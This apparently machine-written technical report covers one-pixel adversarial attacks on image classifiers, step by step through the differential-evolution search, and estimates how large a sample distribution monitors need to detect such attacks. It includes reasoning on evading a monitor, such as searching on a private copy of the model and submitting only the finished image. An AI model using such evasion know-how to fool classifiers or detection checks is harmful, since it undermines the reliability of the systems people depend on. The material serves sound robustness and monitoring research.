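# One-pixel attacks and the limits of monitoring the input distribution

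## Classifiers, adversarial examples and what an input monitor measures

A one-pixel attack is a search for one pixel position and one colour that change an image classifier's answer. A person would give the altered picture the same label as before, such as "ship" or "dog", but the neural network puts it in another class. One-pixel attacks are the extreme case of adversarial examples, which researchers had already found in neural networks by 2014.

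One possible safeguard is a distribution monitor, which raises an alarm when inputs look unlike the reference data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) argues for such checks because machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, giving worse answers without warning when their inputs change. Whether changing a single pixel is an easy way to evade a monitor depends on what the monitor computes.

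### From image to class probabilities

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, bird, cat and ship. Each image has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The file lists all the red values row by row, then the greens, then the blues. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 turns the image into a vector $x$ with 3,072 entries between 0 and 1. Changing one pixel therefore changes at most three entries.

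A classifier is a function from such vectors to class probabilities. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network passes $x$ through a series of layers and arrives at one number per class, the logits $Z(x)_1, \dots, Z(x)_m$. The softmax function then makes these numbers positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}.$$

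The classifier's answer $C(x)$ is the class with the largest $F(x)_i$. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 3, the logit for "dog" is 2.5 and the other eight are 0. The probabilities are then about 0.50 for cat and 0.30 for dog. Adding 0.6 to the dog logit alone changes the answer to dog, with probabilities of about 0.44 for dog and 0.40 for cat. An attacker therefore only has to reverse the order of these two logits. A monitor can track the internal features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final decision layer, instead of the pixels.

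Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ over the data distribution, where $y$ is the correct label for the input $x$. The loss is large when the network gives $y$ a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a model can have a low average loss and still fail on inputs that an adversary has picked.

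### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, while its correct label stays the same. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class; a targeted attack aims at one particular class. To keep the correct label fixed, researchers usually require the altered image $x'$ to stay close to the original $x$, and they measure closeness in three ways:

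- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, whatever the size of each change.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the difference, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single entry, $\max_i |x_i - x'_i|$.

The L0 distance can be counted in two ways. Carlini and Wagner count a changed pixel once, however many of its three colour channels change, but they note that an earlier attack counted each channel separately, so one recoloured pixel could add 3 to the distance. This report uses the per-pixel count.

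The three distances can give very different results when used to compare the same alterations. For example, one alteration of a 32 by 32 image might turn a single black pixel white, while another shifts each of the image's 3,072 numbers by 8/255, a common limit in robustness experiments.

| Alteration | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

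The two perturbations are almost the same size by Euclidean length but at opposite extremes by L0 and L-infinity. Robustness to one does not carry over to the other. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that networks behave differently under L0 and L-infinity attacks and concluded that testing for L-infinity alone may not be enough.

Three attacks from this literature recur in the experiments on monitoring. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which maximises a straight-line approximation of the loss in one step, moving every entry by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

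$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) maximises the loss itself by taking many smaller steps of this kind and bringing the change back within the budget after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change $\delta$ plus a penalty, $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is zero or less exactly when the network gives the attacker's chosen class.

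Goodfellow and colleagues also explain that tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up across many entries. If a unit computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 entries, with weights of average size $w$, then moving every entry by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction moves the sum by $3072\,\varepsilon w$, which is about $96w$ for $\varepsilon = 8/255$. A one-pixel change affects only three entries, each by at most 1, so at a typical position it moves the same sum by no more than about $3w$. A one-pixel attack therefore has to find a place where the network is unusually sensitive. Gradients help less directly in that search, because the L0 distance is not differentiable.

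### Two kinds of monitor

The input distribution $p$ is the probability distribution that produces a system's ordinary inputs, and $q$ is the distribution of the inputs the system receives after deployment. A monitor has samples from both, but usually has no correct labels for the samples from $q$.

A batch monitor runs a two-sample test with the null hypothesis that $p = q$. The test reduces the reference data and the new batch to one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm on clean data. Whoever runs the test sets a ceiling on this rate in advance, called the level $\alpha$; Rabanser and colleagues use the conventional 0.05. *B-tests* (2013) defines test power as the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ. Power depends on the kind of difference, the batch size and, for attacks,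 the adversarial share, which is the fraction of the batch made up of adversarial examples.

A detector that examines one input at a time has less evidence than a batch test. Rabanser and colleagues observe that with only one new example, shift detection becomes anomaly detection. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. A simple version flags an image when its largest softmax probability is low. The false-alarm rate then applies to every image, so at 5 per cent, 10,000 clean images produce about 500 false alarms. A batch test at the same level, run on ten batches of 1,000, produces 0.5 false alarms on average, but its alarms do not identify which image is responsible.

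The most widely used batch statistic in this field is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between samples. It needs a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two images are. A common choice is $k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$, which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with $\sigma$ set to the median distance between images in the pooled data. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula

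$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent inputs from $p$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent inputs from $q$. If images from $p$ resemble each other more than they resemble images from $q$, the middle term fails to cancel the outer two. With $m$ reference images and $n$ new ones, the usual estimate replaces the expectations with averages over pairs:

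$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

This estimate is unbiased and can fall below zero by chance. To set the threshold, a permutation test pools the two samples, randomly splits the images into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. If $p = q$, the original split is like any other random split, so its statistic exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled values only 5 per cent of the time. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the procedure has level exactly $\alpha$.

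Gretton and colleagues also define MMD, equivalently, as the largest gap $\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(y)]$ that any function $f$ in a certain class of smooth functions can produce. This definition makes the differences MMD misses easier to see. For the Gaussian kernel above, the class is rich enough that MMD is zero only when $p = q$. Cruder kernels lack this property. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, cannot separate two distributions that have the same mean and variance but tails of different weight.

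The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one number at a time. Let $F_p(z)$ be the fraction of the reference data with a value of at most $z$, and $F_q(z)$ the same fraction for the new data. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves,

$$D = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|.$$

If 40 per cent of reference images have a red value of at most 100 at some position, and 55 per cent of new images do, then $D$ for that value is at least 0.15. An image has 3,072 colour values, and testing each one at level 0.05 would almost guarantee a false alarm. Rabanser and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. On raw pixels, each test then needs a p-value of about 0.000016 or less.

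This is one reason to reduce the data first, for instance to the ten softmax outputs. Another is that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Reduction cannot add information, since two batches with the same pixel distribution also have the same feature distribution, but it can make an existing difference easier to find in a limited sample. It can also hide a difference, because many images map to the same reduced vector, so inputs can shift while the reduced data stay fixed. Rabanser and colleagues say they do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

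### Three meanings of "the distribution is intact"

The claim that an attack leaves the input distribution intact can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that summary statistics, such as averages, variances and perhaps an MMD estimate on raw pixels, hardly change. Whether this is true depends on which statistics the monitor uses. An attack that brightens a given pixel in half the images and darkens it equally in the other half preserves the average at that position but increases the variance. Gretton and colleagues illustrate the general point with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance, which MMD with a Gaussian kernel can tell apart.

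A separate claim is that each altered input is itself probable under the data distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed the opposite in an early account, in which classifiers work on naturally occurring data but fail at points that have low probability under that distribution. Researchers have since tried to construct misclassified images that do lie within the distribution.

The most demanding claim is that no efficient test can tell altered inputs from clean ones, where "efficient" means running in feasible time on a feasible number of inputs. Cryptographers use a similar notion. Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data, which Gretton and colleagues show with a construction. They collect $m^2$ inputs from a distribution $p$ and let $q$ pick at random from that fixed pool. The two distributions differ, but a sample of $m$ inputs from $q$ has no repeats about 60% of the time, and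 it is then a sample from $p$. A larger pool can make the difference arbitrarily hard to detect. So at any fixed sample size, every test has almost no power against some alternatives, though one-pixel changes are not necessarily among them.

An attack can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another. A lone white pixel in a dark image raises the image's average brightness by at most 1/1024, so the summary statistics stay intact. But the image itself is implausible, because few photographs contain such a dot, and comparing each pixel with its neighbours could detect it. The reverse also happens. Rabanser and colleagues simulate a "knock-out" shift by removing images of one class from the test data. Every remaining image is genuine, so a single-input detector has no anomaly to find, but a batch test can detect the changed mix of classes. Indistinguishability guarantees stable summary statistics,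 because comparing an easily computed statistic is itself an efficient test. It does not guarantee that each input is probable, since the probability of an image may be too hard to compute.

### Shifted inputs and wrong answers

An input monitor measures $p(x)$, the distribution of the inputs, but the owner of a classifier mostly cares how often the model is wrong. Either can change with little change in the other. A new camera lens might tint every image slightly and leave the error rate at 5 per cent. An attacker who alters 50 images in a batch of 1,000 so that the model misclassifies them raises the error rate from 5 per cent to nearly 10, while the other 950 images stay the same.

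Rabanser and colleagues call shifts that damage accuracy malignant and the others benign, and they note that distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. Nobody can compute the new error rate directly without labels, so they train a second classifier to separate new inputs from old, obtain correct labels for the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and check the model on those. This works against an attack only if the second classifier can pick out the altered images.

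With a fixed model and fixed correct labels, the input distribution nonetheless determines the error rate. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the model misclassifies $x$ and 0 if it does not. The error rate is the average of $e$ over the inputs, so an attack that raises it must change $p(x)$. Monitoring this average would detect the change, but computing $e$ requires the correct labels. MMD with a Gaussian kernel compares distributions using only smooth functions, while $e$ can jump from 0 to 1 when one pixel changes colour. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on raw pixels tests only one coordinate at a time. Monitoring internal features is more promising because the network computes its answer from them, so they must change for the answer to change. However, their new values may be typical of the wrong class.

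## The one-pixel attack: method and results

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (preprint 2017, journal version 2019), Su, Vargas and Sakurai measured how often changing a single pixel is enough to change an image classifier's answer. An earlier attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had started from single-pixel changes but went on to alter about 30 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Su and colleagues knew of no systematic test of changing only one pixel.

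### The search problem

An attacker usually maximises the probability of a wrong class while keeping the total size of the change below a limit. Su and colleagues limit the number of altered pixels instead. Let $x$ be the original image, $e(x)$ the change, and $f_{adv}$ the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's class. The problem is then

$$\max_{e(x)}\; f_{adv}(x+e(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e(x)\|_0 \le d,$$

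with $d = 1$ for a one-pixel attack. The altered pixel may take any colour, however far it lies from the original one.

With 256 levels each of red, green and blue, a pixel can take about 16.8 million colours. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so changing one of them can produce about 17 billion different images, too many for an attacker to send to a classifier. Su and colleagues therefore use differential evolution, a search method that needs only the classifier's output for each image it tries. Their version tries at most 40,400 images, or about one in 425,000 of those possible. For a grey 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, there are only about 200,000 possibilities, and an attacker could try them all.

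### Differential evolution step by step

A candidate describes one altered image with five numbers: the column and row of the changed pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. A targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 image works as follows.

1. The attacker draws 400 candidates at random. The coordinates come from a uniform distribution over 1 to 32, and the colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. Nearly a third of those colour values fall outside the range from 0 to 255, so a program has to clip them or draw again.
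2. The classifier processes the 400 altered images. The probability it gives to the target class is the candidate's fitness.
3. For each candidate $x_i$, the attacker picks three candidates at random and combines them into a child.
4. The classifier processes the child. If the child is fitter than $x_i$, it takes the place of $x_i$; otherwise $x_i$ stays.
5. Steps 3 and 4 make up one generation. The search stops when the target class passes 50 per cent, or after 100 generations.

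Su and colleagues print the rule for making a child as

$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r1}(g) + F\,\bigl(x_{r2}(g) + x_{r3}(g)\bigr), \qquad F = 0.5,$$

where $g$ is the number of the generation and $r1$, $r2$ and $r3$ are three different random places in the population. The plus sign inside the bracket is almost certainly a misprint. Standard differential evolution takes the difference between two candidates, hence its name, and with a sum the search could hardly work. Coordinates between 1 and 32 average 16.5, so the average child in the first generation would have the coordinate $16.5 + 0.5 \times 33 = 33$, just outside the image. Its average colour value would be 256, above the maximum. Nor could the search settle: if all candidates had gathered at column 10, a plus sign would send every child to column 20, while a minus sign would leave them where they were.

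Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) print the plus sign again in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, but they describe the term as the scaled difference between two candidates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) print the rule with a minus sign in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*.

Suppose a classifier gives a clean picture a probability of 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", and the attacker wants it to answer "dog". One candidate in the population changes the pixel at column 10, row 20 to the colour (200, 40, 60), which raises the probability of "dog" to 0.24. To make a rival for this candidate, the attacker draws candidates A, B and C.

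| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 12 | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 250 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 90 | 120 | 50 |
| Half of (B − C) | 4 | 4 | 80 | −30 | −20 |
| Child | 18 | 16 | 260 | 60 | 10 |

Red values can't exceed 255, so the program clips 260 to 255. The classifier then gives the picture with this new pixel a probability of 0.31 for "dog". This is higher than the parent's 0.24, so the child replaces its parent. The program compares each of the other 399 candidates with its parent in the same way, so the generation takes 400 queries.

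Because each child competes with only one parent, a strong candidate cannot take over the whole population within a few generations. The step size also adapts. While the candidates are scattered over the image, B − C is large and the children land far away. Once the candidates cluster around a sensitive pixel, the differences shrink and the search refines the position and colour. Su and colleagues leave out crossover, a common extra step that mixes the parent's numbers with the child's.

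The attacker needs the class probabilities, but not gradients or knowledge of the network's structure. If the classifier returned only a label, such as "cat", nearly all candidates would tie and step 4 would have no basis for choosing between them. For an untargeted attack, the fitness can be the probability of the true class, where lower is better.

### Success on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. The layers of such networks slide small filters across the image. For each network, they randomly selected 500 images from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set on the competition site Kaggle. That version contains 300,000 images, and they noticed duplicates, rotations, clipping, blur and random bad pixels among them. The procedure used to make these alterations is not public. The researchers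 later repeated the experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Success rate | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle set, one chosen class | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Kaggle set, any other class | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle set, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original set, one chosen class | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Original set, any wrong class | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

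For the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each other class, and counted an untargeted success if at least one worked. The 68.36 per cent success rate in their abstract is the average across the three networks.

Secondary accounts of these results are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues give 71.66 per cent for NiN, whereas Su and colleagues report 72.85. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 32 studies, reports success of up to 68 per cent on CIFAR-10 without mentioning that this figure comes from the Kaggle set. For ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the network classifies correctly, the rates are between 22.60 and 35.20 per cent.

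Su and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets mainly to image quality. The classifiers are less accurate and less confident on noisy images, and an image close to the boundary between two classes needs a smaller change to cross it.

Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images from the original set, but on the Kaggle set they attacked all images and took the network's own answer as the true label. If a network mistook a cat for a dog and the altered pixel changed its answer to "cat", the attack counted as a success. The network now had the right answer, so the altered image was not an adversarial example.

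This can explain only part of the gap. AllConv's reported accuracy is 86.94 per cent, so it gets about 13 per cent of images wrong. Even if the attack succeeded on all of those, it must also have succeeded on 64 per cent of the images that AllConv classified correctly. The same calculation gives at least 69 per cent for NiN and 57 per cent for VGG16. These minimums assume that the reported accuracies hold for the noisy images, but the networks may be less accurate on them.

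On the original set, the method of counting untargeted successes made little difference. Nine targeted attacks per image gave success rates of 22.67, 32.00 and 30.33 per cent, close to those from a single untargeted search. The comparison is not exact, because Su and colleagues made small changes to AllConv and NiN between the two experiments. VGG16 was the hardest network to fool on the Kaggle set but not on the original one, so the ranking of networks differs between the two sets.

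Some pairs of classes are also much easier to confuse than others. The attack often changed the predicted class of cat images to dog, but hardly ever to automobile. In one extreme case, it could make AllConv classify an image of a dog as any of the other nine classes, each with nearly 100 per cent confidence.

### Larger images and more pixels

Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on 150 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They resized the photographs to 227 by 227 pixels, about 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but kept the same number of candidates and generations. The attack succeeded on 16.04 per cent of the images, though a longer search might have found more. The reported figure cannot be exact, since 24 successes out of 150 would be 16.00 per cent, and with so few images, sampling error alone gives a range of about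 10 to 22 per cent.

On ImageNet, the average confidence in the wrong class was 22.91 per cent. The search lowered the probability of the true class without targeting any particular wrong class, so the remaining probability could spread over many wrong classes.

In a comparison on NiN, Su and colleagues list a success rate of 35.20 per cent for the one-pixel attack, compared with 97.89 per cent for Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's attack with 33 pixels and 93.67 per cent for FGSM, which changes all 1,024. They nevertheless conclude from this comparison that one pixel is enough for most natural images, which is true only of their Kaggle results.

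On the Kaggle set, allowing three pixels to change raised untargeted success to 86.53 per cent and targeted success to 40.57 per cent. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34 and 44.00 per cent. The extra two pixels seem to have added little, but the comparison is uncertain because the paper gives AllConv as the network for both attacks in the main text and NiN for the five-pixel attack in a caption. Extra pixels matter more against hardened models, as discussed in "Filters, pixel repair and training against sparse changes".

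### Random search, queries and colour

The random search in the table above is a baseline for differential evolution. Su and colleagues made 100 attempts per image, each changing a random pixel to a random colour, and counted the image as a success if any attempt changed the network's answer. On AllConv, random search succeeded on nearly three quarters as many images as differential evolution did, but on VGG16 it succeeded on only a quarter as many.

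A calculation shows how common sensitive pixels must be for that to happen. If a share $s$ of an image's 17 billion possible alterations changes the answer, 100 random attempts find one with probability $1-(1-s)^{100}$. That probability reaches one half when $s$ is about 0.7 per cent, or roughly 120 million alterations. So on AllConv, sensitive pixels may have been about that common in half or so of the noisy images. Su and colleagues did not run the baseline on the original test set, where such pixels are presumably rarer.

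The random-search baseline is weaker evidence of how efficient differential evolution is. Su and colleagues describe 100 random attempts per image but also write that both methods used the same number of evaluations, 80,000. If random search had only 100 attempts per image while differential evolution had thousands, the comparison heavily favours differential evolution.

A successful attack took 16,000 queries on average for AllConv, 12,400 for NiN, 20,000 for VGG16 and 25,600 for AlexNet, or between 31 and 64 generations. An attacker who runs the search on the live system therefore sends it thousands of copies of one photograph, each with a different altered pixel. Even a crude two-sample test on raw pixels should distinguish a batch of 1,000 such copies from 1,000 ordinary photographs. To avoid detection this way, the attacker has to search on a private copy of the classifier, or on a similar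 model, and send only the finished image.

The attack changes one pixel by a large amount. Averaged over the three colour channels, the pixel changed by 123 levels out of 255 for AllConv, 133 for NiN, 145 for VGG16 and 158 for AlexNet. In their 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues concede that such a change can be hard to hide because it is all concentrated in one place.

The follow-up therefore allows five pixels but penalises large colour changes. It also compares several variants of differential evolution, with different values of $F$ and kinds of crossover. With the best settings, untargeted attacks succeeded on 72.29 per cent of images for NiN, 78.24 per cent for AllConv and 61.28 per cent for VGG16, all trained on CIFAR-10. On AlexNet the rate was 31.87 per cent. The average change on the three CIFAR-10 networks fell to between 15 and 23 levels per channel.

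Five-pixel images are harder to detect than one-pixel images for a monitor that measures Euclidean (L2) distance. If every channel of the altered pixels changes by the average amount for that attack, the L2 distance from the original image is about 0.9 for one pixel and about 0.3 for five.

### Why one pixel can be enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of tiny changes adding up across thousands of input entries. Su and colleagues point out that this accumulation cannot be necessary, since changing one pixel fooled their networks on many images. But on the original test set, their attack failed on almost two thirds of the images for the most vulnerable network and on more for the others. Accumulation may still explain why attacks on all pixels succeed much more often.

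In a convolutional network, a change to one pixel can spread to every part of the later layers. Each filter computes its output from a small window of the layer below, called its receptive field. With 3 by 3 windows, an altered pixel affects 9 positions in the first layer, 25 in the second and 49 in the third. After 16 such layers, a change at the centre of a 32 by 32 image has reached every position, and fewer layers are needed if some of them shrink the image.

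Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, examined how strongly the change travels along this route. Each filter $k$ in layer $i$ produces a grid of numbers, its feature map $FM_{i,k}$. Vargas and Su run the clean and the altered image through the network, subtract one set of feature maps from the other, and keep the largest difference at each position:

$$PM_i = \max_k \left(FM_{i,k} - FM^{adv}_{i,k}\right).$$

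The result is a propagation map, one for each layer. A second version averages over the filters instead of taking the maximum.

They applied the method to ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. In a successful attack, the difference began small and local, spread in the deeper layers, and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map. At some positions it came close to the layer's largest value for the clean image. So the later layers do not necessarily smooth out a change to one pixel.

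Failed attacks can look the same as successful ones. In one failed attack, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, on a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack. The network still answered "horse", though its confidence fell from 99 to 52 per cent. In a picture of an airplane, the difference also spread widely, but the confidence fell by only one percentage point. Vargas and Su then averaged the maps of 318 successful and 682 failed attacks. The successful attacks lay closer to the centre of the image, but the average size of the difference did not separate the two groups.

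These results show that causing a large disturbance inside the network is not enough for a one-pixel attack to succeed. The disturbance presumably also has to push the features towards another class. A monitor on internal features has no clean copy of the image to subtract, so it cannot compute a propagation map and can only compare the features with those of other images.

Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, excluding any the network already misclassified. The attack succeeded on 2,934 images with LeNet, a small early network, and on 1,638 with ResNet. For each success, they applied the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels and, separately, to a random pixel elsewhere in the image.

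| Success rate | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change, neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change, random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The attack rarely succeeds at random pixels, so an unusual colour is not enough by itself. It succeeds seven to ten times as often at neighbouring pixels, so it does not depend on one exact pixel either. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, since neighbouring pixels feed into many of the same filter windows.

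Vargas and Su go too far in concluding that nearby pixels are equally vulnerable, because about two thirds of the attacks failed when the pixel was moved. Their experiment also cannot separate the effect of shared receptive fields from that of image content, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same part of an object. The similar rates for LeNet and ResNet, which they emphasise, are weak evidence for a general rule because they come from only two convolutional networks.

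### Later attacks and medical images

Later work has mostly tried to make the search cheaper. Morshed and colleagues describe three examples:

- In 2023 Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen introduced OPPSLA, which automatically writes short attack programs. It needed about a third of the queries of differential evolution, and programs for VGG-16 transferred better to another network, ResNet18.
- RISOPA, a method of 2024, combines evolutionary search with hints from gradients. It ran 57 times as fast as differential evolution with similar success, but requires partial access to the model.
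- OPA4HR, published in 2026, targets high-resolution images. It cut the number of queries by about half on networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

Searches that need fewer queries weaken the argument that a monitor could catch the attacker, though a third of 12,400 queries is still more than 4,000 near-identical images.

Medical images are another common target. According to Morshed and colleagues, Korpihalkola, Sipola and others attacked an IBM model that detects dividing cells in 64-by-64-pixel images of breast tissue, a task in cancer diagnosis. The attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time, and the model's confidence in cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Making normal tissue look cancerous was harder. In a different experiment with larger images, a one-pixel attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 medical classifier from 88 to 69 per cent.

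According to the review, Tsai and Lin found that grey medical images were more robust than colour ones. This is plausible because an attacker can change only one value in a grey pixel, instead of three in a colour pixel.

The review's figures need checking. It attributes a 58.68 per cent success rate on LeNet to Su and colleagues, but the figure matches Vargas and Su's 2,934 successes in 5,000. Its text gives 83 per cent for a fast method named CriPI, but its own table shows that this figure is for five pixels. It also draws a conclusion about greyscale images from the breast-tissue experiments, although it lists that dataset as colour. Its citation for a study of traffic signs leads to a paper on stereoscopic depth maps.

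### Gaps in the evidence

Morshed and colleagues' criticism of the field is more useful than the success rates they report. Most of the 32 studies they review use a narrow range of data, often CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or artificial patterns, and they rate only four as highly diverse. Each pixel carries a larger share of the information in such small images, so the attack may look stronger than it would be on larger ones. Digital attacks that work may also fail after ordinary processing such as compression, as discussed in "Evidence from deployed systems".

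The studies also measure different things. Most report an attack success rate, fewer report how the classifier's confidence changes, and only a few give the number of queries or the running time. Studies also calculate the success rate differently. Su and colleagues included misclassified images in their Kaggle results, while Vargas and Su excluded them. Morshed and colleagues rate 28 of the 32 studies as reproducible but count only two with complete code. They decline to rank the attack methods because the studies differ in their data, networks and evaluation procedures.

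The largest gap is that none of the 32 studies measured whether the design of vision transformers, the type of network behind many current image systems, gives any protection against one-pixel attacks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and exchanges information between every pair of patches.

Vision transformers could be either more or less vulnerable to one-pixel attacks than convolutional networks. In a typical patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the altered pixel is one of 256, so its effect might be diluted. But attention between patches can spread a disturbance across the whole image in a single layer, while a convolutional network needs many. Morshed and colleagues rightly warn against treating the lack of data as evidence of robustness, but elsewhere in their review they list vision transformers among the networks that make natural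 images less vulnerable, without a measurement to support it.

Morshed and colleagues may also have missed relevant experiments, because their search ended in February 2026 and they could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that passed a first screening. Their search record also has a problem, because it lists 3,113 results from Google Scholar but only 282 different papers from all three databases together. At least 2,831 of the Google Scholar results would have to be duplicates of one another. The absence of transformer results in the 32 papers they reviewed, all but a few of them on convolutional networks, therefore does not prove that nobody has run the experiment.

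## How far a one-pixel change moves the input distribution

The success rates of one-pixel attacks do not show how far a stream of altered images departs from ordinary ones, which is what a distribution monitor has to detect. The data that Su and colleagues published are enough for an estimate. The figures below are original arithmetic built on published measurements, and no experiment has confirmed them. They rest on these assumptions:

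- The reference sample contains clean CIFAR-10 images. The new sample contains equally many other images from the same source, each with exactly one altered pixel.
- The alteration raises the red, green and blue values of that pixel by 133 levels out of 255 each, or 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the average size of the change that Su and colleagues report for Network in Network.
- The altered pixel is equally likely to lie at any of the 1,024 positions, whatever the picture shows.

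The second assumption makes the attack easier to detect because it overstates how far the average moves. A value above 122 cannot rise by 133 without passing the maximum of 255, and real attacks darken some pixels.

### Average brightness

The simplest monitor compares the average brightness of the two samples. One altered pixel raises the mean of an image's 3,072 values by $0.52/1024$, or about 0.0005.

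Whether a test can detect so small a shift depends on how much clean images differ in brightness. *Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) lists the standard deviations of the three colour channels in CIFAR-10 as 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262, so the variances of all 3,072 values add up to

$$1024 \times (0.247^2 + 0.243^2 + 0.262^2) \approx 193.$$

Part of this total comes from differences in overall brightness between images. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) applied principal component analysis to a different set of object images. This method finds the directions along which a dataset varies most, and the direction from dark to bright accounted for about 24 per cent of the variance. If the share is the same in CIFAR-10, and if this direction weights all values equally, the variance of an image's mean brightness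 is $0.24 \times 193/3072 \approx 0.015$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.12.

For a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the standard formula for the number of images in each sample is

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{0.12}{0.0005}\right)^2 \approx 0.9 \text{ million}.$$

Each of the two samples would need to be fifteen times the size of the full CIFAR-10 dataset. If brightened and darkened pixels balance out, no sample would be large enough.

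Compressing the images first can make a one-pixel change harder to detect, because compression can remove most of the change while keeping most of the natural variation between images. Rabanser and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to 32 principal components, which keep roughly 80 per cent of the natural variance. But the 1,024 possible one-pixel changes are all at right angles to one another, so 32 components can keep, on average, at most 32/1,024, or about 3 per cent, of their squared length.

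### One colour value at a time

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a single colour value has little to work with, because only one image in 1,024 has an altered value at any one position. If $F_p$ is the distribution function of the clean value and $G$ that of the altered value, the new sample follows

$$F_q(z) = \frac{1023}{1024}\,F_p(z) + \frac{1}{1024}\,G(z).$$

The curves $F_p$ and $F_q$ are therefore never more than 1/1,024 apart. With $n$ images in each sample, the test raises an alarm at the 5 per cent level when the gap exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold falls to 1/1,024 only when $n$ reaches about 3.9 million.

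The Bonferroni correction for 3,072 tests raises the constant from 1.36 to 2.42 and the required sample to about 12 million. This figure is rough. An alarm on any one of the 3,072 values is enough, which lowers the sample needed. But the gap reaches 1/1,024 only if every altered value lies above every clean one, and real pixel values overlap, which raises the sample needed.

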